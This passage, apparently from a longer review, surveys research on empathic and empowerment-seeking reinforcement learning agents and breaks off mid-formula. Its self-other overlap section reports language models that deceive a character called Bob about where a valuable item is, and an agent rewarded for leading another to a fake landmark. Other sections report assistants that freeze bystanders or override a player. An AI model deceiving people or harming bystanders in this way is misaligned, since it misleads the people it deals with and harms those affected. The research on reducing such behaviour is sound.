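In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable model of its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They worried that such an agent would find undesirable ways to get its reward, such as forcing people to smile or seizing the channel that delivers the reward. They proposed using rewards only at the start, after which the agent would learn which states of the world are valuable, partly by adopting the values of others. It would represent its world as containing other agents, each with its own program and history, and work out what each one valued. For simplicity,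 they first assumed that the other agents' programs had the same form as the agent's own.

"Universal empathy" goes further than self-reference because the agent adopts other agents' values instead of assuming they share its own. The idea remained mostly theoretical, but in one experiment a simple learner received extra "social" rewards for a limited period, and a copy of the values it had learned then became a permanent part of its reward.

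In 2018, Raileanu and colleagues built a working system called Self Other-Modeling. As Mohamed and colleagues describe it, an agent infers another's goal by running its own policy on what the other observes. If the partner heads for a blue square, the agent looks for the goal that would have led the agent itself there. This works only for goals the agent could have had. The method's purpose is to predict the partner, which an agent can do without giving any weight to the partner's welfare.

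### Changing places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) added that weight to prevent harms that a designer fails to anticipate. For example, someone who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to penalise it for vacuuming the cat. The golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated inspired their approach.

Their algorithm extends the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. It trains two networks. The first, Q, learns in the usual way what each action is worth to the agent itself. After an action that brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, its target is

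y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action *a′*. The program then finds the other agent and constructs an imagined state *s̃* in which the two have changed places. It uses Q, the agent's own values, to estimate what the best action there would be worth. The second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns a mixture of the two:

y_emp = βy + (1 − β)γ max Q(s̃, a′)

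The number β is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at 0 it considers only the other.

Suppose the robot can make one of two moves. The first is worth 60 to the robot but leaves the cat in a spot the robot would value at 10. The second is worth 50 to the robot and leaves the cat in a spot the robot would also value at 50. With β = 0.5, the moves score 35 and 50, so the robot takes the second. It switches to the first when β rises above 0.8.

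In the first experiment, a robot shared a small room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while the cat left the room if it was harmed. The cat was the only danger, so a selfish robot gained by getting rid of it. This makes the experiment a better test of concern for others than one where helping doesn't conflict with the robot's own reward.

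The less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, though they eventually found a way to survive without harming it. A standard Q-learner that received a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned to avoid doing so, but only because its designer had anticipated the cat.

In the second experiment, a robot could collect nine batteries or leave some for a human who moved at random. Each agent's first battery was worth 1, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4. If it takes five and the human takes four, they get 4.0 and 3.4, a total of 7.4. Robots with β = 1 hoarded the batteries, those with β = 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human, and β = 0.5 gave the most equal division.

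Bussmann and colleagues built much of this by hand. They gave the program a way to identify the other agent and swap it with the robot, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. They considered only one other agent at a time and chose settings in which the same things were good or bad for both.

The imagined values are also less accurate than they look. The robot learned Q with a wandering cat nearby, and the imagined state puts a cat where the robot had been. The robot therefore judges the cat's position as if the nearby danger were another aimless cat rather than a robot with a goal. Taking the best next action also assumes that the cat will move as skilfully as the robot would. These errors evidently did little damage in such a small room, but a large, fast robot would badly underestimate its threat to a child if it imagined another child in its place.

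### Imagining chocolate for liquorice

A person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can still understand somebody who is enjoying liquorice, by imagining it to be chocolate. With this example, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, introduce a system that drops the assumption that others want the same things. (It has no connection with the European robotics project of the same name.)

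EMOTE grew out of Sympathy, a 2022 framework in which a learning agent watches another agent that follows a fixed policy and infers its rewards by inverse reinforcement learning. The learner then trains on a weighted average of its own reward and the inferred one, with the weight set by a formula based on both agents' value estimates. The scale of a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour, so Sympathy rescales the inferred rewards until their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own. This can go badly wrong if the method overestimates a trivial reward, such as the penalty for taking a step, because the rescaling then shrinks all the important ones.

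EMOTE uses the learner's own values to fix the scale. A neural network, the imagination network, takes the scene that the other agent sees and produces an altered version of it. Training reduces two quantities at once:

L = (1 − δ) × (mismatch in action) + δ × (change to the scene)

The first is the mismatch between what the learner would do in the altered scene and what the other agent did in the real one. The second keeps the alterations small, and δ sets the balance between them. Suppose the learner seeks green pellets and the other agent seeks red ones. The other agent has a red pellet to its left and a green one below, and goes left. For the learner to go left too, the network has to swap the colours. The program then feeds the altered scene to a copy of the learner's own value network, which in effect gives the other agent's red pellet the value that a green one has for the learner.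 It calculates a reward for each step by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action taken.

Senadeera and colleagues tested the system in four games. In two of them, the learner could step on a button to open a door that locked away the other agent or one of its pellets. This lowered the learner's reward by 1 and gained it nothing. In the other two, pressing the button temporarily let the learner harm the other agent for a reward of 10.

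Learners with EMOTE usually opened the door, and they harmed the other agent less often than selfish learners or those with Sympathy did. Sympathy's estimates varied with the layout. It inferred a strong reward for pressing the button in one door game and a slight penalty in the other, where its learners opened the door less often. In one of the harm games, Sympathy failed to infer that being harmed was bad, and its learners did about as much harm as selfish ones. Hand-written swaps reduced harm more than EMOTE did, so a designer who knows which things correspond can do better than the network.

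Researchers can inspect the altered scenes to check what the learner has understood. In the harm games, when the button's status was 0, meaning the other agent was dangerous, the network replaced it with a value between 0.76 and 0.88. When the status was 1, the network replaced it with a value between 0.12 and 0.24. The network had learned that the other agent flees when the learner can harm it, just as the learner flees when the roles are reversed.

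But EMOTE still models the other agent's desires as being as strong as the learner's. An agent that mildly prefers red pellets and one that will starve without them both walk left. If the learner's own pellets are worth 10, EMOTE assigns the red pellet a value of about 10 in either case. Senadeera and colleagues consider this common scale an advantage because it keeps the combined reward stable, but it also makes it very hard for the learner to discover that another agent needs something more than it does.

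### A reward model trained on oneself

Mohamed and colleagues applied self-reference to groups in which every agent is learning. During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the others but only its own rewards. It trains a reward model *f* to predict those rewards from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, and then applies the same model to agent *j*:

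r̂_j = f(o_j, a_j, o′_j)

If eating an apple has brought the agent a reward of 1, the model predicts a reward of 1 when *j* eats an apple. When all agents receive the same rewards for the same events, as in the main experiments, this prediction estimates *j*'s actual reward. Each agent also stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them. Otherwise, an agent that had settled into cleaning the river would forget the reward for eating an apple and could no longer predict it for others.

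Some versions add a look-ahead, in which the agent uses its own critic to estimate how well it would do from *j*'s next position, so that it doesn't treat *j* as poor while *j* is cleaning.

The estimates can enter learning in two places. One is the reward, where they replace the true rewards in a formula such as benevolence or inequity aversion. The other is the policy update. Here the agent's reward stays selfish, but the program changes how strongly it reinforces each action. It scores *j*'s latest step by how much better it went than the agent's critic expected:

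score_j = r̂_j + γV(o′_j) − V(o_j)

where V is the critic's estimate. The program combines these scores over later steps, averages them across the other agents and adds the result, multiplied by a weight α, to the agent's own advantage. In Escape Room with five agents, α was 3. Suppose that after pulling the lever, an agent's own advantage is −0.5 and the others' average score is 0.6, both on a standardised scale. The total is −0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.3, so training makes pulling the lever more likely although the agent was penalised for it.

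Anyone who inspected only such an agent's rewards would conclude that it was selfish. Its designer still built in concern for others, but through the learning rule, where it is easier to miss than in a reward function.

### Who bears the cost

In Escape Room, selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. The best self-referenced learners reached the highest possible total of 17, as did agents with true rewards. They could tell that a partner at the open door had gained 10 because they had gained 10 there themselves. Agents with benevolence in the reward and no look-ahead stayed at 0 because they had never got out and so had not learned that getting out was worth anything. Success also depended on the settings. At least one of the 16 self-referenced variants reached the best total at every group size from two to twelve, but no more than three did at any size above two.

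The results for five agents in Clean Up show how differently groups can divide a similar harvest.

| Agents' concern and source of rewards | Apples in total | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence, self-referenced, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence, self-referenced, in the update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
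| Inequity aversion, self-referenced, in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The self-referenced, inequity-averse group produced about 12 per cent less than the benevolent group with true rewards, in which two agents did nearly all the cleaning. But the inequity-averse group shared the harvest almost evenly, with each agent eating about a fifth of the apples. It divided the cleaning a little less evenly, with the two poorest agents doing 51 per cent, compared with an equal share of 40 per cent.

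The even division seems to come from inequity aversion. Those two groups differ in what their agents care about as well as in whether they can see each other's rewards, and benevolent agents that used self-referenced estimates in the reward also left their poorest member with nothing. Much of the harvest seems to come from the look-ahead. Of the two inequity-averse groups, the self-referenced one did much better, but the look-ahead roughly doubled its total. Without it, that group would have produced less than the one with true rewards. The experiment does show that agents can learn to cooperate without access to each other's rewards.

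Commons Harvest was harder. The reward model had to learn from image features developed for another purpose, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. The best self-referenced group, with benevolence in the update, collected 416 apples, compared with 211 for selfish learners and 657 for benevolent agents with true rewards. However, one agent collected about 560 of those 657. The poorest agent did best among the selfish learners, with 28 apples, compared with about 8 in the self-referenced group and fewer than 1 in the group with true rewards. Prosperity was most equal in a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored everyone else, so a fair outcome in this game is poor evidence that the agents care about one another.

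In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, losing 1 each time, while the same two left. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this with a ledger, in which each agent keeps a running average of everyone's estimated returns across episodes. The ledger reduces the gains of any agent that has been ahead of the others. With it, inequity-averse agents took turns often enough that the poorest gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

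The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently regardless of what the others were about to do. The chance that exactly three of five pull it is then 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 0.18, which matches what the researchers observed. Giving benevolent agents a shared ledger of true returns barely helped, because it showed who had been giving up reward but gave the agents no way to agree on whose turn it was.

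### Seeing less, and wanting different things

In these experiments, every agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares, the inequity-averse agents that had cooperated well in Clean Up harvested nothing. Their estimates of each other's rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure, and adding it to agents with true rewards ruined their harvest as well. Each agent's critic had learned to value what that agent could see and misjudged views of other parts of the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

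Agents with benevolence in the policy update still gathered about 1,280 apples after the change, and 1,725 when they had a memory. Benevolent agents with true rewards and a memory gathered 2,196 and again left their poorest member with nothing.

The researchers also tested agents with different preferences by having two of the five agents in Clean Up earn 2 per apple instead of 1. A self-referenced agent cannot see this difference, so it values everybody's apples at its own rate. The poorest agent nevertheless earned more in the self-referenced groups than in the groups with true rewards. It earned 224 compared with 117 under inequity aversion, and 101 compared with 1 under benevolence.

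Even agents with access to the true values made no clear use of them. In every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether self-reference misleads an agent that would otherwise act on a difference in values. The difference was also mild, since every agent still wanted apples.

### Making self and other alike inside a network

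All of these systems estimate another's reward or value and then use that estimate, whereas self-other overlap training changes a network's internal activity. AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* introduced the method in July 2024 as a way to make AI systems less deceptive, drawing on brain research. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more similar activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, when they feel pain and when they see others in pain. People with psychopathic traits show less similarity than usual.

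Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the method on three language models. They ran each model on pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model itself has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers that pass through a chosen layer of the network, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets:

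L = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

In the test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive item. Bob asks the model which room the item is in. The model knows, and its answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the room with the cheap item instead. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
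| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed the same for the smallest model and fell by about 5 per cent for the other two. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When he and the model had seen an object in different places, two of the models always answered correctly when asked where Bob believed it to be, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral, the smallest, still deceived almost every time. Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues (2025) presented the same experiments to a wider audience in *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning*.

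The reductions in deception are large, but the training came close to teaching the model the answer. A thief choosing a room for itself picks the one with the valuables, so if training makes the model treat "which room would you suggest to Bob" like "which room would you suggest to yourself", it will tell Bob the truth. The model now favours Bob at the expense of its own stated goal, which resembles care. But the experiment measured only whether the model deceived Bob, not whether it would make an extra effort to help him.

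Carauleanu and colleagues also ran a test with reinforcement learning. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed it. They rewarded the blue agent when the red agent was near the fake landmark, so the blue agent learned to lead it there first. They then continued training with the same reward while making the blue agent's activations more similar between times when the red agent was nearby and times when it was out of range. They also penalized the blue agent for departing too far from its original movements. Afterwards, it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

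A simpler explanation than empathy fits this result. An agent whose internal activity is the same whether or not another agent is near has learned to ignore its companion. It heads straight for the goal, and the red agent benefits by following it. The same training might make an agent walk past a companion in trouble, because it would react as if no other agent were there.

The overlap may also fade when overlap training stops. Suppose the overlap leads an agent to value a partner's drink of water at 2, because the situation resembles one in which the agent itself drinks. The agent receives no reward when the partner drinks. If each such experience moves the estimate halfway towards zero, it falls to 1, then 0.5, and after ten drinks it is about 0.002. Ordinary learning corrects the effect of the resemblance as it would any other error. In the experiment with the two landmarks, the method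 overcame a reward for deception, but the researchers kept applying the overlap loss throughout that training.

Complete overlap would be useless, because a household robot asked for a sandwich needs to know that the sandwich is for the person who asked. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that many tasks depend on the distinction between self and other, and aim to reduce it only as far as performance allows. They also want to test the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods, the kind of deception that most worries safety researchers.

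### When the other wants something else

All these methods risk projecting the agent's own reward onto a being that wants something else. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat.

For example, the robot might find a cat asleep on a cushion and be able to either leave it there or carry it to the socket. Carrying the cat lowers the robot's own reward by 1. In the robot's experience, sockets give a reward of 10 and cushions give none.

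| Action | Robot's own reward | Robot's estimate for the cat | Actual value to the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cat to the socket | −1 | 10 | −20 |
| Leave it on the cushion | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a selfishness of 0.5, the robot values carrying the cat at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 and leaving it at 0, so it picks the cat up. If it used the cat's actual values, it would value carrying the cat at −10.5 and leaving it at 2.5, so it would let the cat sleep.

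A completely selfish robot would also let the cat sleep, because carrying it is a nuisance. The robot interferes only if its selfishness is below 10/11, or about 0.91. The more the robot cares about the cat, the more strongly it favors the action that harms the cat. Improving the robot's model of its own reward would not help, because that model is already perfect.

Overlap training has a similar problem. In the training prompts, the model and Bob always had the same goal, so the model gave Bob what he wanted by treating him like itself. If Bob had wanted the cheap item, treating him this way would have sent him to the wrong room.

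The obvious remedy is to treat self-reference as a first guess and correct it by watching what the other agent does. Bussmann and colleagues suggest something similar for a robot's first meeting with a new kind of agent, and Mohamed and colleagues propose combining self-reference with inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot is initially 90 per cent sure that the cat shares its tastes, and the only alternative it considers is the cat's actual values. It scores carrying the cat at 3 and leaving it at 0.25. The robot then sees the cat walk away from a socket. A cat that liked sockets would do this one time in ten, and any other cat nine times in ten. The robot's confidence drops to 50 per cent, the scores change to −3 and 1.25, and it leaves the cat alone.

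A single observation is enough here, but only if the cat is free to walk away. If the robot carries the cat to the socket and holds it there, the robot will never see the evidence that it was wrong.

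## Rewarding an agent for widening another's options

A robot that can't tell whether a cat wants the cushion or the wall socket could open the door and let the cat decide. Several groups have turned this idea into a reward. Their agents earn reward when another agent becomes able to do more, without guessing what that agent wants.

The idea works because people usually do better at whatever they are after if they are alive, have resources and can move about. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a theoretical result by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible rewards keeps more future states within reach. Because the result covers only most rewards, a particular person's goals may be an exception.

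### Measuring options in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state *s* as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

*A* is a sequence of *T* actions, S_T is the state that follows it, and *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S_T. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never use.

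Suppose a person can reach any of four cells, each by a different move. If the person picks among the moves with equal probability, the uncertainty about the final cell is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of it, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If a closed door leaves only one cell reachable, every move ends there, so there is no uncertainty to remove and empowerment is 0. A helper whose reward is the person's empowerment therefore gains 2 bits by opening the door, without knowing which cell the person wants.

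Empowerment measures control as well as variety. If the floor is slippery, so that each move reaches the intended cell 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent, the person can still reach all four cells. But their empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits, because their choice of move has less influence on where they end up. If the floor is so slippery that every move is equally likely to lead to any of the four cells, their empowerment is 0.

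### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has, such as one for avoiding collisions:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The number *c* is an other-regarding weight on what the person can do, not on the person's reward. In the researchers' example, heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could carry the person down the hallway or clear a path and let the person walk, and the researchers wanted an assistant that clears the path.

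They first tested it in a grid where a simulated person headed for a goal and a helper could move blocks too heavy for the person. In one set of 100 trials, the person started at the centre with a block on every side. A helper that inferred the goal from the person's moves always succeeded when it was given two candidate cells that included the true goal. It succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when every cell was a candidate, and in 55 per cent when the true goal was not one of its two candidates. The empowerment helper always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inferring helper had two candidates that included the true goal.

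The goal-inferring helper failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence about the goal. The helper rewarded for increasing the person's empowerment avoided this failure, because moving the block away would have increased it.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each player had a copilot, a program that could override their commands but could not see the site. Each player flew 50 episodes with a copilot that had an empowerment bonus and 50 with one that did not, in varying order. Computing true empowerment would have taken too long, so the bonus was the variance in the craft's final position over ten sequences of random commands. The success rate was 17 per cent without the bonus and 33 per cent with it. Players found that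 the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

The improvement is large, but the study is weaker evidence for helping without knowledge of the goal. Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, so their training depended on the goal even though they could not see it. The player and the copilot also controlled the same craft, so the bonus measured what the craft could do under random commands, regardless of who gave them, and could rise when the copilot took over. Some players noticed that they had less control of the side thrusters. When the researchers set *c* too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which leaves the craft more directions to move in than landing does.

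### Three measures of choice

To calculate another agent's empowerment, a helper must know which actions that agent can take and simulate their results. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by observation, so they replaced empowerment with simpler measures of how much choice the leader (the agent being helped) has.

Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps. Entropic choice is the uncertainty about where the leader will be after *n* steps, given how it actually behaves:

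EC = H(S_{t+n} | s_t)

Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action, H(π(a | s)). If actions have predictable results, entropic choice equals empowerment calculated with the leader's own policy instead of the policy that maximizes it. In the two-agent version, the helper treats its own actions as given when it calculates entropic choice. Otherwise, it could earn reward by moving unpredictably.

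A leader at a crossroads with four exits has a discrete choice of 4. If it takes each exit equally often, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it takes one exit 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, its entropic choice is only 0.24 bits, although the same exits are open. By the entropic measure, a leader that knows where it is going seems to have very little choice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their first experiments on a small grid. They trained the leader to seek an apple, froze its policy, and then trained a helper rewarded only for how much choice the leader had. In the door scenario, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The helper stood on the switch and the leader got its apple when the horizon was long and the discount factor was higher,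 but the helper did not learn to open the door with short horizons and the lower factor.

In the dead-end scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, so the leader needed only a clear path. With the higher discount factor, helpers with a long horizon kept out of the way, but those with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go next. The researchers present this as a failure of their method and suggest choosing the settings carefully or adding a constraint. Assistance via Empowerment was at least as sensitive to the horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both scenarios.

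Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice served the leader about as well as one that received the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, the leader fled from three pursuers. When its partners cooperated instead of acting randomly, its average immediate choice rose from 26.9 to 56.7 per cent of the maximum, and its average reward rose from −7.55 to −2.11. The researchers then trained three protectors to maximise the leader's choice. The pursuers caught the leader less often with these protectors than with no protectors, randomly acting ones, or ones that shared the leader's reward.

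Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that agents did better without the leader's reward than with it because they got feedback more often. Protectors that shared the leader's reward learned mainly from catches, each of which took away 10 points, whereas the amount of choice the leader has changes at every step.

In both larger games, the program calculated immediate choice from the leader's trained policy. The leader had learned that policy from its own reward, so the helper indirectly received information about the leader's goals. Immediate choice is also a flawed sign that the leader is doing well. An agent is just as undecided when its options are all equally worthless as when they are all equally good, so it gets the same score in both cases. In these games the measure rose with the leader's reward, but it need not do so elsewhere.

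The helper on the grid was rewarded for widening the leader's options and gained nothing else by standing on the switch, so it would have stood there even for a leader that could never repay it. The reward was built in, but the behaviour was emergent, because nobody had told the helper what the door was for. Whether the helper's behaviour amounts to care for the leader's welfare depends on whether having more options makes the leader better off.

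### Larger worlds and language models

Simulating random futures becomes impractical as the world grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train networks to recognise which later states follow from a given situation. One network receives the person's current action and another does not. Comparing them gives the assistant's reward:

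r ≈ log [P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation)]

If a person's step makes the state that follows four times as likely as it is on average, the step counts for 2 bits. The average of these values over the person's actual behaviour is the mutual information between actions and later states, which the researchers call effective empowerment.

In the block-moving grid, the method matched Assistance via Empowerment with two blocks. It did much better with five, seven or ten blocks, where the older method did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players.

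| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper is a useful baseline because it beat Assistance via Empowerment in every kitchen. The new method improved on the random helper by 21 to 40 per cent.

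Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. With a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, so high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. However, the average is over goals spread evenly across all states, and the proof assumes that every state is reachable. Real people's goals cluster, and a guarantee about the average goal doesn't guarantee reward for a person with a particular goal. Effective empowerment also depends on habit. A person who always turns left has none, even if many doors are open on the right, so the assistant would earn no reward for keeping those doors open.

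Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Their reasoning is that people have little influence while writing something predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. For each training example, the program takes a piece of existing code and finds the longest continuation for which

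−log₂ P(continuation) < η

where a language model supplies the probability *P*. Suppose η is 0.32, which means that *P* must stay above 0.8. If the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

Ellis and colleagues compared this assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other model's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant. In tests with a simulated programmer, a small model trained this way led to correct programs more than twice as often as the best alternative.

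The programmers may simply have liked being interrupted less, since the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. The training measures only how predictable the suggested text was, which gives a rough upper limit on the influence the programmer would have had by typing it. It doesn't measure what the programmer can do after accepting the suggestion. All the tasks were competition problems, where the goal is fixed in advance, so the study provides little evidence about programmers who are still deciding what to build.

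### Groups that seek their own or another's empowerment

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which every agent maximises empowerment. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as noise that makes its own future harder to control. The researchers call an agent egoistic if it maximises its own empowerment and altruistic if it maximises that of another agent they specify.

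The first experiment used two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the other down. Pendulums of similar strength, also egoistic, could reach the top together. When the right pendulum was altruistic, the left one got upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have got upright on its own.

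The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without any other motive, the flock soon moved in one direction and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. Egoistic agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another flock of 100, 99 agents worked to empower the remaining one, their leader. They lined up with one another while the leader moved against them, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

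The two streams are emergent, since no agent was rewarded for forming them, but the altruism was built in by replacing the agent's own empowerment with another agent's in the formula. The flock with a leader also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on which agent the designer chooses to benefit. Ninety-nine agents lost freedom for the benefit of one, and their objective did not include that loss.

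### Options that nobody wants

A kitchen control panel that can make any of four meals gives its user 2 bits of empowerment. A panel that makes no food but can switch ten lamps on and off in 1,024 patterns gives 10 bits. An assistant choosing between them to maximise its user's empowerment would install the lamp panel and leave the user without food.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of error has no upper limit. The paper compares empowerment with people's ability to attain possible goals, and with how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In random environments built to exclude the obvious failures, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

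The mutual information between people's goals and their results can also stay the same when they no longer achieve those goals. Suppose someone rewires a lift so that each button leads to a wrong floor, and no two buttons lead to the same one. Passengers who trust the labels never get where they want to go, but an observer who knows the wiring can still tell from where they end up which floor each one wanted, so the mutual information hasn't changed.

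Sometimes people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has far fewer choices of holiday, yet an assistant should not discourage people from having children. The hovering copilot and the helper that blocked the dead end made this mistake on a small scale, since each preserved options that someone had good reason to give up by landing or entering the passage. Myers and colleagues add that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward and train an assistant to reduce an opponent's options.

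### Bystanders

An assistant can also widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and summed it over the episode, discounting later steps. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

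Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each assistant with two objectives. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
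| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The range from 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two objectives, and the results for assistants that maximised empowerment range only from 27 to 56 per cent. The harm was a side effect under both objectives. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

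The last row shows the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's future options, so it had less to gain by freezing the bystander. If that is right, this simplification protected the bystander, and predicting its movements more accurately might have removed the protection.

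Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects these figures. A random assistant sometimes moves a box out of a trapped bystander's way by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering, even though it would have done no harm compared with having no assistant. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment rather than how much they lost.

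The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before reaching their goals. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48 per cent. The bystander's own reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly.

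### Whose options, how far ahead, and how to add them up

The joint reward depends on whom the designer chooses to favour, which measurement can't settle. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer. A designer who wants to reward an agent for widening people's options has to decide whose options count, how far ahead to look and how to combine the results.

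Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to make these decisions explicit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal *g*, they calculate *C*, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

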